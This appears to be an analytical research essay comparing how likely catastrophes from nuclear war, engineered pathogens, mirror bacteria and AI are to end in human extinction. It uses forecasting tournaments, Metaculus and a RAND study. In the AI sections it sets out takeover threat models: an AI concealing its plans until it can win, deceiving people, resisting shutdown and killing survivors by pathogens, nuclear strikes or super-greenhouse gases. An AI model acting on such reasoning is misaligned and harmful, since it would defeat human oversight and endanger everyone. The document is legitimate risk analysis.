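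A power law has no upper limit and doesn't account for islands, immunity or the scarcity of hosts. Forecasters who think the last survivors are especially hard to reach should therefore give extinction a much lower probability than the power law does. The superforecasters and the biorisk experts both did this for natural pathogens, and the superforecasters also did it for engineered ones. But the biorisk experts' forecast for engineered pathogens was close to what a power law predicts, as if the last 90% of humanity were hardly more difficult to kill than the first 10%.

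These comparisons are rough because the forecasts for 1% come from the main tournament and the others come from the smaller survey that followed. Still, the difference between 1.6 and 28 within the same small group suggests that its members thought engineering could remove most of the limits on natural disease.

Clancy also estimated how likely an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity is to cause extinction, once technology makes such a pathogen possible. He got 0.2% from the superforecasters' answers and 3.9% from the experts'. Dividing the experts' medians directly gives about 10%. His 3.9% is lower mainly because he compares an extinction risk averaged over the years to 2100 with the pandemic rate before 2050, when the experts expected pandemics to be most frequent.

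The disagreement affects Clancy's analysis of whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm if it also brings dangerous biotechnology sooner. Leaving extinction aside, both groups expected so few deaths that the benefits were clearly greater. With extinction included, the experts' forecasts imply that faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-term future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years.

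### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical, could escape several of the usual limits at once. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses mostly left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA. A mirror bacterium would have them all reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) warned that such bacteria could endanger people, animals, plants and the environment. According to JCVI, a genomics institute, the article's 38 authors worked in nine countries, published a 300-page technical report alongside it, and thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

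Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* adds that mirror bacteria could avoid natural predators and spread through ecosystems even from a small initial population. A bacterium that could live in the wild wouldn't die out as human hosts became scarce, and social distancing would offer little protection. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* summarises the technical report's warning that the organisms could spread worldwide, fatally infect people, and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Survivors might then also lose part of their food supply.

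Countermeasures might not help enough. According to the technical report, which the journalist Micah Hanks quotes, releasing mirror viruses that attack the bacteria could reduce the bacterial population but "would have little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm.

Later assessments have treated the danger as serious but unproven. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, restates the concern about immune evasion and disease in people, animals and plants. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which people who wrote the warning organise meetings about the risk, requested the workshop, so the proceedings aren't independent confirmation. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical.

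Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group that issued the warning, said there wasn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. One uncertainty is whether mirror bacteria would find enough food, since many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* says the warning covers only bacteria that feed on organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, partly because they couldn't use our cells to reproduce.

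None of these assessments gives a probability of extinction, but mirror bacteria could raise the ratio even if they are an unlikely cause of catastrophe. If they caused 5% of catastrophes from engineered pathogens, and half of those they caused ended in extinction, compared with 1% of the rest, the overall ratio would be about 3.5%. The XPT forecasts were made two years before the public warning, so many participants had probably never considered this possibility.

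The warning could also reduce the danger. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the people who wrote it had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believed nobody was still actively pursuing mirror bacteria. However, RAND notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. If these laboratories all refrain, the overall ratio for engineered pathogens will be lower because fewer catastrophes will be of this especially dangerous kind.

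### Objections to high estimates

Some critics accept that pandemics could be catastrophic but doubt that they could cause extinction. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* takes this position, which implies a very low extinction-to-catastrophe ratio. Thorstad goes further, arguing that Ord's one-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics lacks support. In his view, Ord shows that biotechnology is advancing, that laboratories leak and that some groups want to kill many people, but not how anyone could make a pathogen that ends humanity.

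Thorstad points out that the risk assessment behind Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second estimate modelled at most 80 million deaths, a tenth of the number needed for a catastrophe. He also quotes an expert who concluded that the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a battle. He disputes the common claim, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat, that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought human extinction.

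One commenter replied that a programme using 1985 technology is weak evidence of what people could do in 2085, and that there can't yet be direct evidence about biotechnology that doesn't exist. Another answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect is unclear. Both points are reasonable, but neither supports a particular probability. Thorstad's claim that most experts are sceptical is hard to verify, since critics found that it relied on a few papers and one small panel.

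Information hazards make the dispute harder to settle. Someone who knew of a plausible way to kill everyone would have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of a public explanation is weaker evidence against the danger than it would be in most fields. But outsiders can't check a secret argument, and they shouldn't assume that one exists.

Thorstad also doubts Ord's much lower estimate of one in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He says nobody believes that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The objection is clearly correct for the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, because COVID-19 killed much less than a tenth of humanity and so wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

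Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because he suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The XPT participants most worried about AI (the top third) gave asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes a 0.14% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave them 0.01%. Worry about AI doesn't seem to explain a 14-fold gap on natural risks, which suggests that some people are more pessimistic in general. Williams also expects the XPT's biorisk experts to be more worried than typical biosecurity specialists, because of how they were recruited.

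General pessimism can't fully explain the experts' high ratio for engineered pathogens, though. They gave natural pathogens a ratio of only about 1%, so they must have had some reason to think engineered ones were different. That reason may be wrong, but their forecasts matter even to a reader who mostly trusts the superforecasters. Weighting the experts' forecasts at 10% and the superforecasters' at 90% gives a 1.2% chance of catastrophe and a 0.11% chance of extinction. The resulting ratio is about 9%, almost eight times the superforecasters' own, because the experts' forecasts contribute more than nine-tenths of the combined extinction risk.

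## Why would a catastrophe caused by AI be more likely to end in extinction?

People survive wars and pandemics partly because neither a warhead nor a virus looks for survivors. The killing in a nuclear war mostly stops when the weapons run out and the climate recovers, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. The case for a high AI ratio is that an AI system might not stop. The argument has four premises:

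1. An AI system has goals that conflict with human survival, and enough power to kill a tenth of humanity.
2. It continues to operate after its first attack, so it can adapt to resistance, combine several weapons and prevent survivors from rebuilding.
3. It has a reason to kill even people who can't threaten it, or it changes the planet in ways that nobody can survive.
4. It is able to kill people in the remotest places.

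If all four premises are true, a catastrophe caused by this system would probably kill everyone. This conclusion depends most on premise 3, because an AI that only wanted to stop people from switching it off could leave everyone else alone once it had defeated governments and armies, even if it could easily kill them.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes a forecaster who thought that any AI system with goals far enough from what people intended to kill 60% of humanity would very likely not care about sparing the rest. The forecaster expected such a system to want the energy and materials that people use and to remove even minor resistance, and thought its building projects could kill people as a side effect.

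However, the premises describe only one kind of AI catastrophe, so they imply a high ratio for AI in general only if such systems cause a large share of AI catastrophes.

### Would an AI bother to kill everyone?

Many XPT teams doubted that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. In the team rationales that Hadshar published, perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people, the tournament's threshold for extinction. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about 10,000. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which pose so little threat that people have no reason to exterminate them. A third thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, wouldn't search every small island and jungle village.

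These are strong objections if the AI kills in self-defence. Several teams thought an AI might attack people to stop them from shutting it down, but that motive disappears once nobody can do so. After that, hunting down villagers would use resources and achieve nothing.

The objections are weaker if people die as a side effect. One team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding, and another imagined an AI cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold. Competing AI systems might also destroy humanity while fighting each other. None of this would require a search for survivors, since even a villager in Papua New Guinea needs oxygen. Many large mammals went extinct as humans spread, and some forecasters in the follow-up study cited this as a precedent, although other animals, such as raccoons, survived.

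Sceptics replied that an AI could find far more resources in space, that violence is risky and uses up resources, and that people might be more useful alive. One forecaster answered that Earth's resources would matter most early on, before the AI expanded into space. The sceptics also expected AI systems to learn human values from human data. They accepted that dangerous goals were possible but saw no good reason to think them much more likely than harmless ones. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%.

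Most of these replies affect the chance of a catastrophe more than the ratio. An AI that shared human values or left for space wouldn't kill a tenth of humanity. Three sceptics ranked the argument that extinction requires a long chain of unlikely steps as their main disagreement with the other side. That argument also mainly affects the chance of a catastrophe, because if an AI system has deliberately killed 800 million people, most of those steps have already happened. The objections that directly lower the ratio concern what happens next, especially the resources needed to reach the last survivors and the lack of a motive to do so.

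### Would it wait until it could win?

A second argument for a high ratio is that AI catastrophes of intermediate size would be rare. A capable system planning to take over would have good reason to behave well until it expected to succeed, because people would probably shut it down if it tried and failed. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives another reason to wait. An AI that can't replace human workers still depends on them for things like electricity, and if it built an army of ordinary robots to replace them, people would notice and attack before it had finished. An AI that waited until it could manage without people might by then also be able to kill them all.

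If hostile AI systems turn out to be more patient, the ratio would rise without extinction becoming any more likely. Suppose AI causes extinction in 10 of 1,000 possible futures and a catastrophe with survivors in another 40, so the ratio is 20%. If greater patience means that 30 of those 40 catastrophes never happen, the ratio rises to 50%, even though AI still causes extinction in only 10 futures.

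Waiting also has risks for the AI. Its developers could retrain or replace it, or a rival system could act first. An AI that expected to be switched off next month might prefer a 5% chance of success to none. It could also misjudge its chances. Some failed attempts could kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone stopped them.

Many other AI catastrophes would involve no plan to take over. XPT teams worried about AI in energy, food and financial systems, and about armed forces that adopt AI without understanding it. A faulty AI warning system could start a nuclear war, or terrorists could use AI to design a virus. Such disasters could kill a tenth of humanity, but their extinction-to-catastrophe ratio would probably be close to that of a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that didn't involve AI.

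One sceptic in the follow-up expected AI to be so widespread that almost any disaster on this scale, short of an asteroid impact, would involve it. This forecaster put the chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within five years at 1.5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.2%, a ratio of about 13%. The ratio would be lower with the usual threshold of 10% of humanity.

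The formula for engineered pathogens also works for AI. Write h for the share of AI catastrophes caused by systems that deliberately turn against humanity, k for the share of those that end in extinction, and r for the ratio among all other AI catastrophes. Then

ratio = h × k + (1 − h) × r.

Suppose 60% of catastrophic attacks by a hostile AI would end in extinction, compared with 2% of other AI catastrophes, which is about the superforecasters' ratio for nuclear war. Their 18% ratio for AI would then imply that about 28% of AI catastrophes are deliberate attacks by AI. The AI experts' 25% ratio would imply about 40%, and the 5% ratio of the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers would imply only about 5%. A person could therefore accept the 18% ratio and still expect most AI catastrophes to be accidents or misuse. But someone who accepts it and thinks only 30% of attacks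 would end in extinction has to believe that most AI catastrophes, about 57%, are deliberate attacks.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

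RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways an AI might start a nuclear war: governments could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive leaders with false information, or it could take control of the weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the researchers expected some people to survive, partly because there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

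The researchers were more worried about pathogens. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. An AI could release them so that they spread quickly around the world. It would then have to infect or kill the communities that had isolated themselves, possibly after the power stations and data centres it relied on had shut down for lack of workers. The researchers couldn't say whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but they couldn't rule it out.

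The clearest threat was deliberately heating the planet. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are much stronger than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of their hypothesis, although it was unclear what role AI would play.

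They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't discover its plan;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive.

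The RAND study doesn't give probabilities, so it can't confirm or refute a particular ratio. It supports a low ratio for accidents and for misuse by people who aren't trying to kill everyone. It also seems to contradict the XPT teams that imagined extinction as a side effect. But an AI would need to hide the greenhouse gases it produced only while people could still stop it. After a takeover, it could change the climate openly for its own purposes, without wanting anyone to die. RAND's conclusion about accidents is therefore more convincing for a first attack than for what an AI might do after a takeover.

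### How could the ratio be higher than that of the weapons?

The superforecasters gave ratios of only 1.9% for nuclear weapons and 1.3% for pathogens. The ratio for an AI that used these weapons could be higher because it could use them together, aim them at survivors and attack again. The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers noted that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres followed. They also thought a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

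If an AI attacked repeatedly and killed 90% of the people still alive each time, seven attacks would reduce 8 billion people to 800, whereas one would leave 800 million. Later attacks would probably be harder, since the survivors would be scattered, hidden and expecting them, so it could take many more than seven. But an AI could change its strategy if it failed to reach an island, which a virus can't do.

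One of the best reasons to expect survivors after a nuclear war would also apply less to an attack by an enemy of this kind. Rodriguez's argument relies on separate groups of survivors having largely independent fates. Their fates would be much less independent if a single AI attacked all the groups and learned from each attack.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that killing the last survivors would be easy once humanity had lost control. An AI could order some people to kill others, and past genocides needed no advanced technology. There would also be no hurry, because humanity probably wouldn't regain control and the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

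This is a good answer to doubts about whether an AI could reach remote communities, but it doesn't explain why an AI would want to. An AI in no hurry might also not finish until after 2100, which lowers the ratio for forecasts that stop then. A sceptic in the follow-up made a similar point, asking why an effectively immortal AI would rush to kill everyone when it could slowly sterilise them.

### Forecasts that assume advanced AI

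If AI catastrophes are hard to survive because the AI is so capable, forecasters should expect more extinction risk in a future with very capable AI. The survey that asked XPT participants to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 also asked about transformative AI, defined as AI that raises world output in one year to more than 15% above its previous record.

| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
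|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was more than four times as high when they assumed AGI, and the experts' was three times as high. This fits the view that capability matters, but it doesn't show that the ratio of extinction to catastrophe rises, because the survey had no matching question about catastrophe. If AGI raised the probability of catastrophe by the same factor, the ratio wouldn't change.

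The increase may also be partly an artefact of the question's wording. Hadshar labels all these figures as AI extinction risk, but the wording she gives for the AGI question covers only the probability of human extinction, with no mention of AI as the cause or of the threshold of 5,000 people. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%, so some of them could have answered 1% to the AGI question without thinking AGI made any difference.

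The fourfold and threefold increases are clearly rough, because the forecasts behind them seem inconsistent when read literally. If the superforecasters' risk of extinction from AI is 1% given AGI by 2070 and 0.225% overall, their chance of AGI by 2070 can't be more than 22.5%. For the experts, the same calculation gives a maximum of 33%. Yet the superforecasters expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and the experts by 2046. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the later survey used a different definition of AGI and medians needn't be consistent with one another.

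Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk under AGI but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The experts apparently thought that if AGI killed everyone, it would probably do so within a few decades. The superforecasters may have expected later catastrophes, slower extinctions or both.

### Forecasters who disagreed about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were AI experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

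The two groups hardly persuaded each other. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

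The institute also asked both groups about several separate outcomes, including one in which AI halves the population without causing extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues give the medians for 2100. The last row of the table is the sum of the medians for the three kinds of extinction, divided by the sum for all four outcomes.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction deliberately | 0.5% | 0.03% |
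| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, but not to extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Extinction as a share of these outcomes | 76% | 6% |

The concerned group's probability that AI would kill at least half of humanity was about 19 times the sceptics', and their implied ratio of extinction to catastrophe was about 13 times as high. The two groups therefore disagreed almost as much about whether an AI catastrophe would end in extinction as about whether one would happen. In the XPT, the ratios of superforecasters and AI experts had differed only by a factor of 1.4. The institute chose the follow-up participants because they disagreed, so their answers show the range of informed opinion better than its centre.

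Both ratios would probably be lower under the usual definition of catastrophe, which is the loss of a tenth of the population instead of half. The questions also cover only "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, so they leave out disasters caused by weaker systems, which are the easiest to survive. Adding medians is also imprecise, but this can hardly explain a 13-fold difference.

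The concerned group attributed about three-quarters of its extinction risk to AI systems that intentionally kill everyone, while the sceptics attributed half of a much smaller risk to people who use AI as a weapon. If an AI catastrophe is mainly a war or attack with better weapons, there is little reason to expect a much higher extinction-to-catastrophe ratio than for other wars and attacks, and the sceptics' 6% isn't much higher.

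Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the sceptics expected AI's physical abilities to develop more slowly than its cognitive ones, and society to respond to early signs of danger. They gave only a 0.2% chance that AI systems would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. If that happened, their median for existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also reports that the groups disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which bears directly on the ratio.

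Moral values seem to have mattered less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed arguments that AI optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and likewise found that the two groups differed mainly in their predictions and their understanding of causes.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make the typical person's life very unhappy, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The concerned group's median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

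We can infer little about extinction from this agreement. The sceptics put the chance of one of these bad outcomes before 2100 at 7.6%. Futures in which most people were still alive but very unhappy accounted for about 6.5 percentage points of that, and extinction for only 0.06.

### Losing control without dying out

If an AI took permanent control but left survivors, it would cause an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense without causing extinction. Suppose that of every 100 AI catastrophes, 20 kill everyone, 30 leave survivors who never regain control, and humanity recovers from the other 50. The extinction ratio is 20%, but the ratio for existential catastrophe is 50%. Someone who becomes more confident that an AI would spare remote villagers should lower the extinction ratio but not necessarily the other, since a few thousand villagers couldn't regain control.

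Takeovers without mass deaths would widen this gap. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks humanity could lose all its power and die out either quickly, after an attack by a rogue AI, or gradually. If the example also included ten gradual takeovers that people live through, dividing existential catastrophes by catastrophes would give 60%, while the extinction ratio would remain 20%.

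There are fewer ways for nuclear war or a pandemic than for AI to permanently ruin humanity's future while billions of people survive, so using estimates of existential risk probably exaggerates how much greater AI's extinction risk is. The size of the exaggeration depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. The follow-up defined it as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. One participant calculated that output that low implied the death of at least 85% of humanity. The definition therefore excluded a takeover that left a large and productive population.

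One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% during the project, after giving more weight to takeovers that don't immediately kill everyone. For example, an AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep people alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant tentatively gave such takeovers a 10% chance. Under Ord's definition, the participant would have had no reason to lower the estimate, because humanity would still have lost control of its future.

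## How much of the gap comes from the way questions are asked and answered?

An AI system that set out to kill everyone might use a pathogen. A forecaster could count those deaths under AI, engineered pathogens or both, and the choice would change the extinction-to-catastrophe ratios even if the forecaster's expectations about the future stayed the same. The ratios also depend on the wording of the survey questions, the choice of respondents and the method used to combine their answers. The gap between AI and nuclear war is less sensitive to most of these problems than the gap between AI and pandemics.

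### Which danger gets the blame?

XPT forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", in the wording Hadshar quotes. An extinction that followed a nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system would fit both this question and the tournament's nuclear question, which covered deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without nuclear weapons. Because forecasters answered a separate question about each danger, they could count the same war twice.

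Metaculus allows less double counting. Tamay's question asks whether a catastrophe would be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode", and the rules require it to result "principally from the deployment" of AI systems. Forecasters therefore have to choose a main cause, but two people could reasonably choose different ones for the same war.

XPT teams treated AI's involvement in other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, as an AI risk. One team quoted by Hadshar listed AI "used in areas with existing catastrophic risks (war, nuclear material, pathogens)". Another imagined a military computer virus that passes a test of its ability to start nuclear wars and then starts a real one. Both passages come from rationales about catastrophe. The rationales about extinction deal mostly with deliberate attacks and side effects of an AI's other projects. Some forecasters may therefore have considered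 a broader set of events when estimating the probability of catastrophe than when estimating that of extinction.

The superforecasters' medians can show how much attribution matters. In 100,000 possible versions of the century, they imply 2,130 AI catastrophes, including 380 extinctions; 4,000 nuclear catastrophes, including 74 extinctions; and 800 engineered pandemics, including 10 extinctions. Suppose AI errors started 500 of the nuclear catastrophes, and 10 of those killed everyone. Suppose also that a hostile AI used a pathogen in 200 of the AI catastrophes, and 100 of those ended in extinction. The table shows how the ratios change if a forecaster counts the first group as AI catastrophes or the second as engineered pandemics.

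| Attribution | AI ratio | Nuclear ratio | Engineered-pathogen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original medians | 18% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 500 wars moved from nuclear to AI | 15% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 200 pandemics moved from AI to pathogens | 15% | 1.9% | 11% |

Moving the 500 wars from the nuclear count to the AI count lowers AI's ratio because only 10 of them end in extinction, a smaller share than for other AI catastrophes. The nuclear ratio hardly changes, since the wars are about as likely to end in extinction as other nuclear catastrophes. If 30 of them ended in extinction, they would be more likely to do so than the average nuclear catastrophe but less likely than the average AI one. Moving them would then lower both ratios, to 16% for AI and 1.3% for nuclear weapons.

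The pandemics have a much larger effect. They raise the pathogen ratio almost ninefold because the superforecasters expected so few extinctions from pathogens that even 100 more out of 100,000 futures make up most of the total.

If a forecaster reattributed only AI catastrophes that kill everyone, they would have to count about 240 of the 380 as nuclear to make the AI and nuclear ratios equal. That is implausible if nuclear weapons are a poor way to kill everyone. RAND's researchers thought they were, and wrote in Scientific American that even an AI that targeted the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Making the AI and pathogen ratios equal requires moving only about 110 of the 380. RAND's researchers did consider pathogens a plausible means of extinction, so a different attribution rule could remove much or all of that gap.

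The phrase "AI failure-mode" may also lead forecasters to leave out some catastrophes. If terrorists use AI to design a virus, the AI has done what its users wanted, so a literal reader might not call it a failure. Forecasters may also think of a machine takeover more readily than a failed power grid. Suppose that 30 of 100 AI catastrophes are attempted takeovers and 70 are accidents or cases of misuse. If 18 of the attempted takeovers and one of the other catastrophes end in extinction, the ratio is 19%. A forecaster who leaves out 50 of the survivable accidents and misuse cases gets 38%. This may be one reason, besides the looser threshold of near extinction, why Metaculus' ratios for AI have been higher than the XPT's.

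Forecasts for other dangers could also include some of the risk from AI. XPT participants who gave high probabilities for one danger tended to do so for all of them. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests that some may have expected progress in AI to increase biological and nuclear risks. He can't distinguish this explanation from a general belief that the world is fragile, or from pessimism.

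### Why medians can mislead

The published XPT ratios divide one group median by another. Three invented forecasters show what can go wrong.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Ben | 4% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Clara | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |

Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives 2.5%, but this combines Clara's extinction forecast with Ben's catastrophe forecast. No forecaster's own ratio is 2.5%, and the median of their ratios is 1%.

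The median ratio isn't necessarily the best summary either. A reader who trusts all three equally should average their probabilities first, which gives 5% for catastrophe and 0.21% for extinction, and then divide to get 4.3%. Anna's ratio counts for less in this calculation because she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, so if one happened, it would be evidence that Ben or Clara understood the danger better. Averaging the three ratios directly gives them equal weight and produces 17%.

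The ratio of medians equals the median of individual ratios if the forecasts are symmetrical, so that for each person who gives three times the median probability for catastrophe and ten times the median for extinction, another gives a third and a tenth. Real forecasts are unlikely to be this symmetrical, especially when some people answer zero. Using the ratio of medians could therefore make any of the XPT ratios too high or too low. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the participants' individual ratios, even though nearly all participants answered both questions.

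The closest substitute is Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024), which uses the individual XPT forecasts for extinction but not for catastrophe. Grilo converted the forecasts into annual risks, left out answers of zero, and combined superforecasters and experts in several ways. The geometric mean in the table averages the forecasts' orders of magnitude, so a few very high answers affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean.

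| Method | AI extinction per year | Nuclear extinction per year | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10 |
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

The choice of method changes each extinction risk by a factor of about 22, but it changes the ratio between the AI and nuclear risks by a factor of less than two. Switching from medians to means raises the nuclear extinction forecast 16-fold and the AI one ninefold. If the same switch raised both catastrophe forecasts by equal factors, the gap between the two extinction-to-catastrophe ratios would shrink by a little over 40%, and AI's ratio would still be several times that of nuclear war.

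Metaculus asks for the ratio directly, which avoids dividing medians that come from different people. This matters because different groups of people answer each question on the site. At the end of 2024, Tamay's question about catastrophes from "other risks" had 30 forecasters, while the one about AI had more than 360. But a directly elicited median gives equal weight to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost impossible and someone who expects one. How the forecasts are combined also matters less here than for tiny probabilities. When the median for AI was 68%, the mean on Tamay's page was 60%.

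### Very small probabilities

In a survey, several hundred members of the public first gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to what superforecasters and experts had said. The Forecasting Research Institute then showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again, using odds instead of percentages. According to Karger in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude, to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

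A change of this kind affects the ratio mostly through the numerator, because only extinction forecasts are small enough for people to lose their sense of scale. The public's original nuclear ratio was 20%. If their extinction estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, as it did for AI, and their catastrophe estimate stayed the same, the ratio would be one in three million. Their catastrophe estimate would probably fall too, but Karger gives no figures for that.

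AI's share of the total extinction risk changed much less, from 40% before the new question to 50% after it. The experiment therefore gives much more reason to doubt the absolute size of the ratios than to doubt that AI's is relatively high. It can't settle whether AI's ratio is relatively high, because comparing AI with nuclear war would also require the new nuclear estimates.

It is also unclear what caused the fall, because the new question changed both the format and the examples. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the format alone would matter, since people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins. Another thought the examples mattered more, and proposed testing the odds format with only familiar examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. In a later survey, the institute removed the rarest examples and found that several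 respondents chose the lowest number on offer. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the XPT participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still matter. If better wording lowered the superforecasters' AI extinction forecast a thousandfold but didn't change their catastrophe forecast, their ratio would be about 0.02% instead of 18%. The employee's argument is reasonable, but nobody had run the experiment on superforecasters or domain experts when Karger gave the interview in 2024.

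Experience with policy doesn't guarantee good judgment of small numbers. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Reference events can also correct underestimates. When Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, she first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000.

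Questions of this kind have known answers, so researchers can use them to test ways of asking about rare events. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading such an experiment in 2024, and its first few hundred participants did better with some methods than with others. In 2025 the institute still described its methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming. A separate 2024 study tested whether people give less distorted answers when asked for a full distribution of possible values instead of only an average. An irrelevant high or low number in the question influenced answers 2.4 times as much when people gave only an average. The study wasn't about extinction, but asking for a distribution might help there too.

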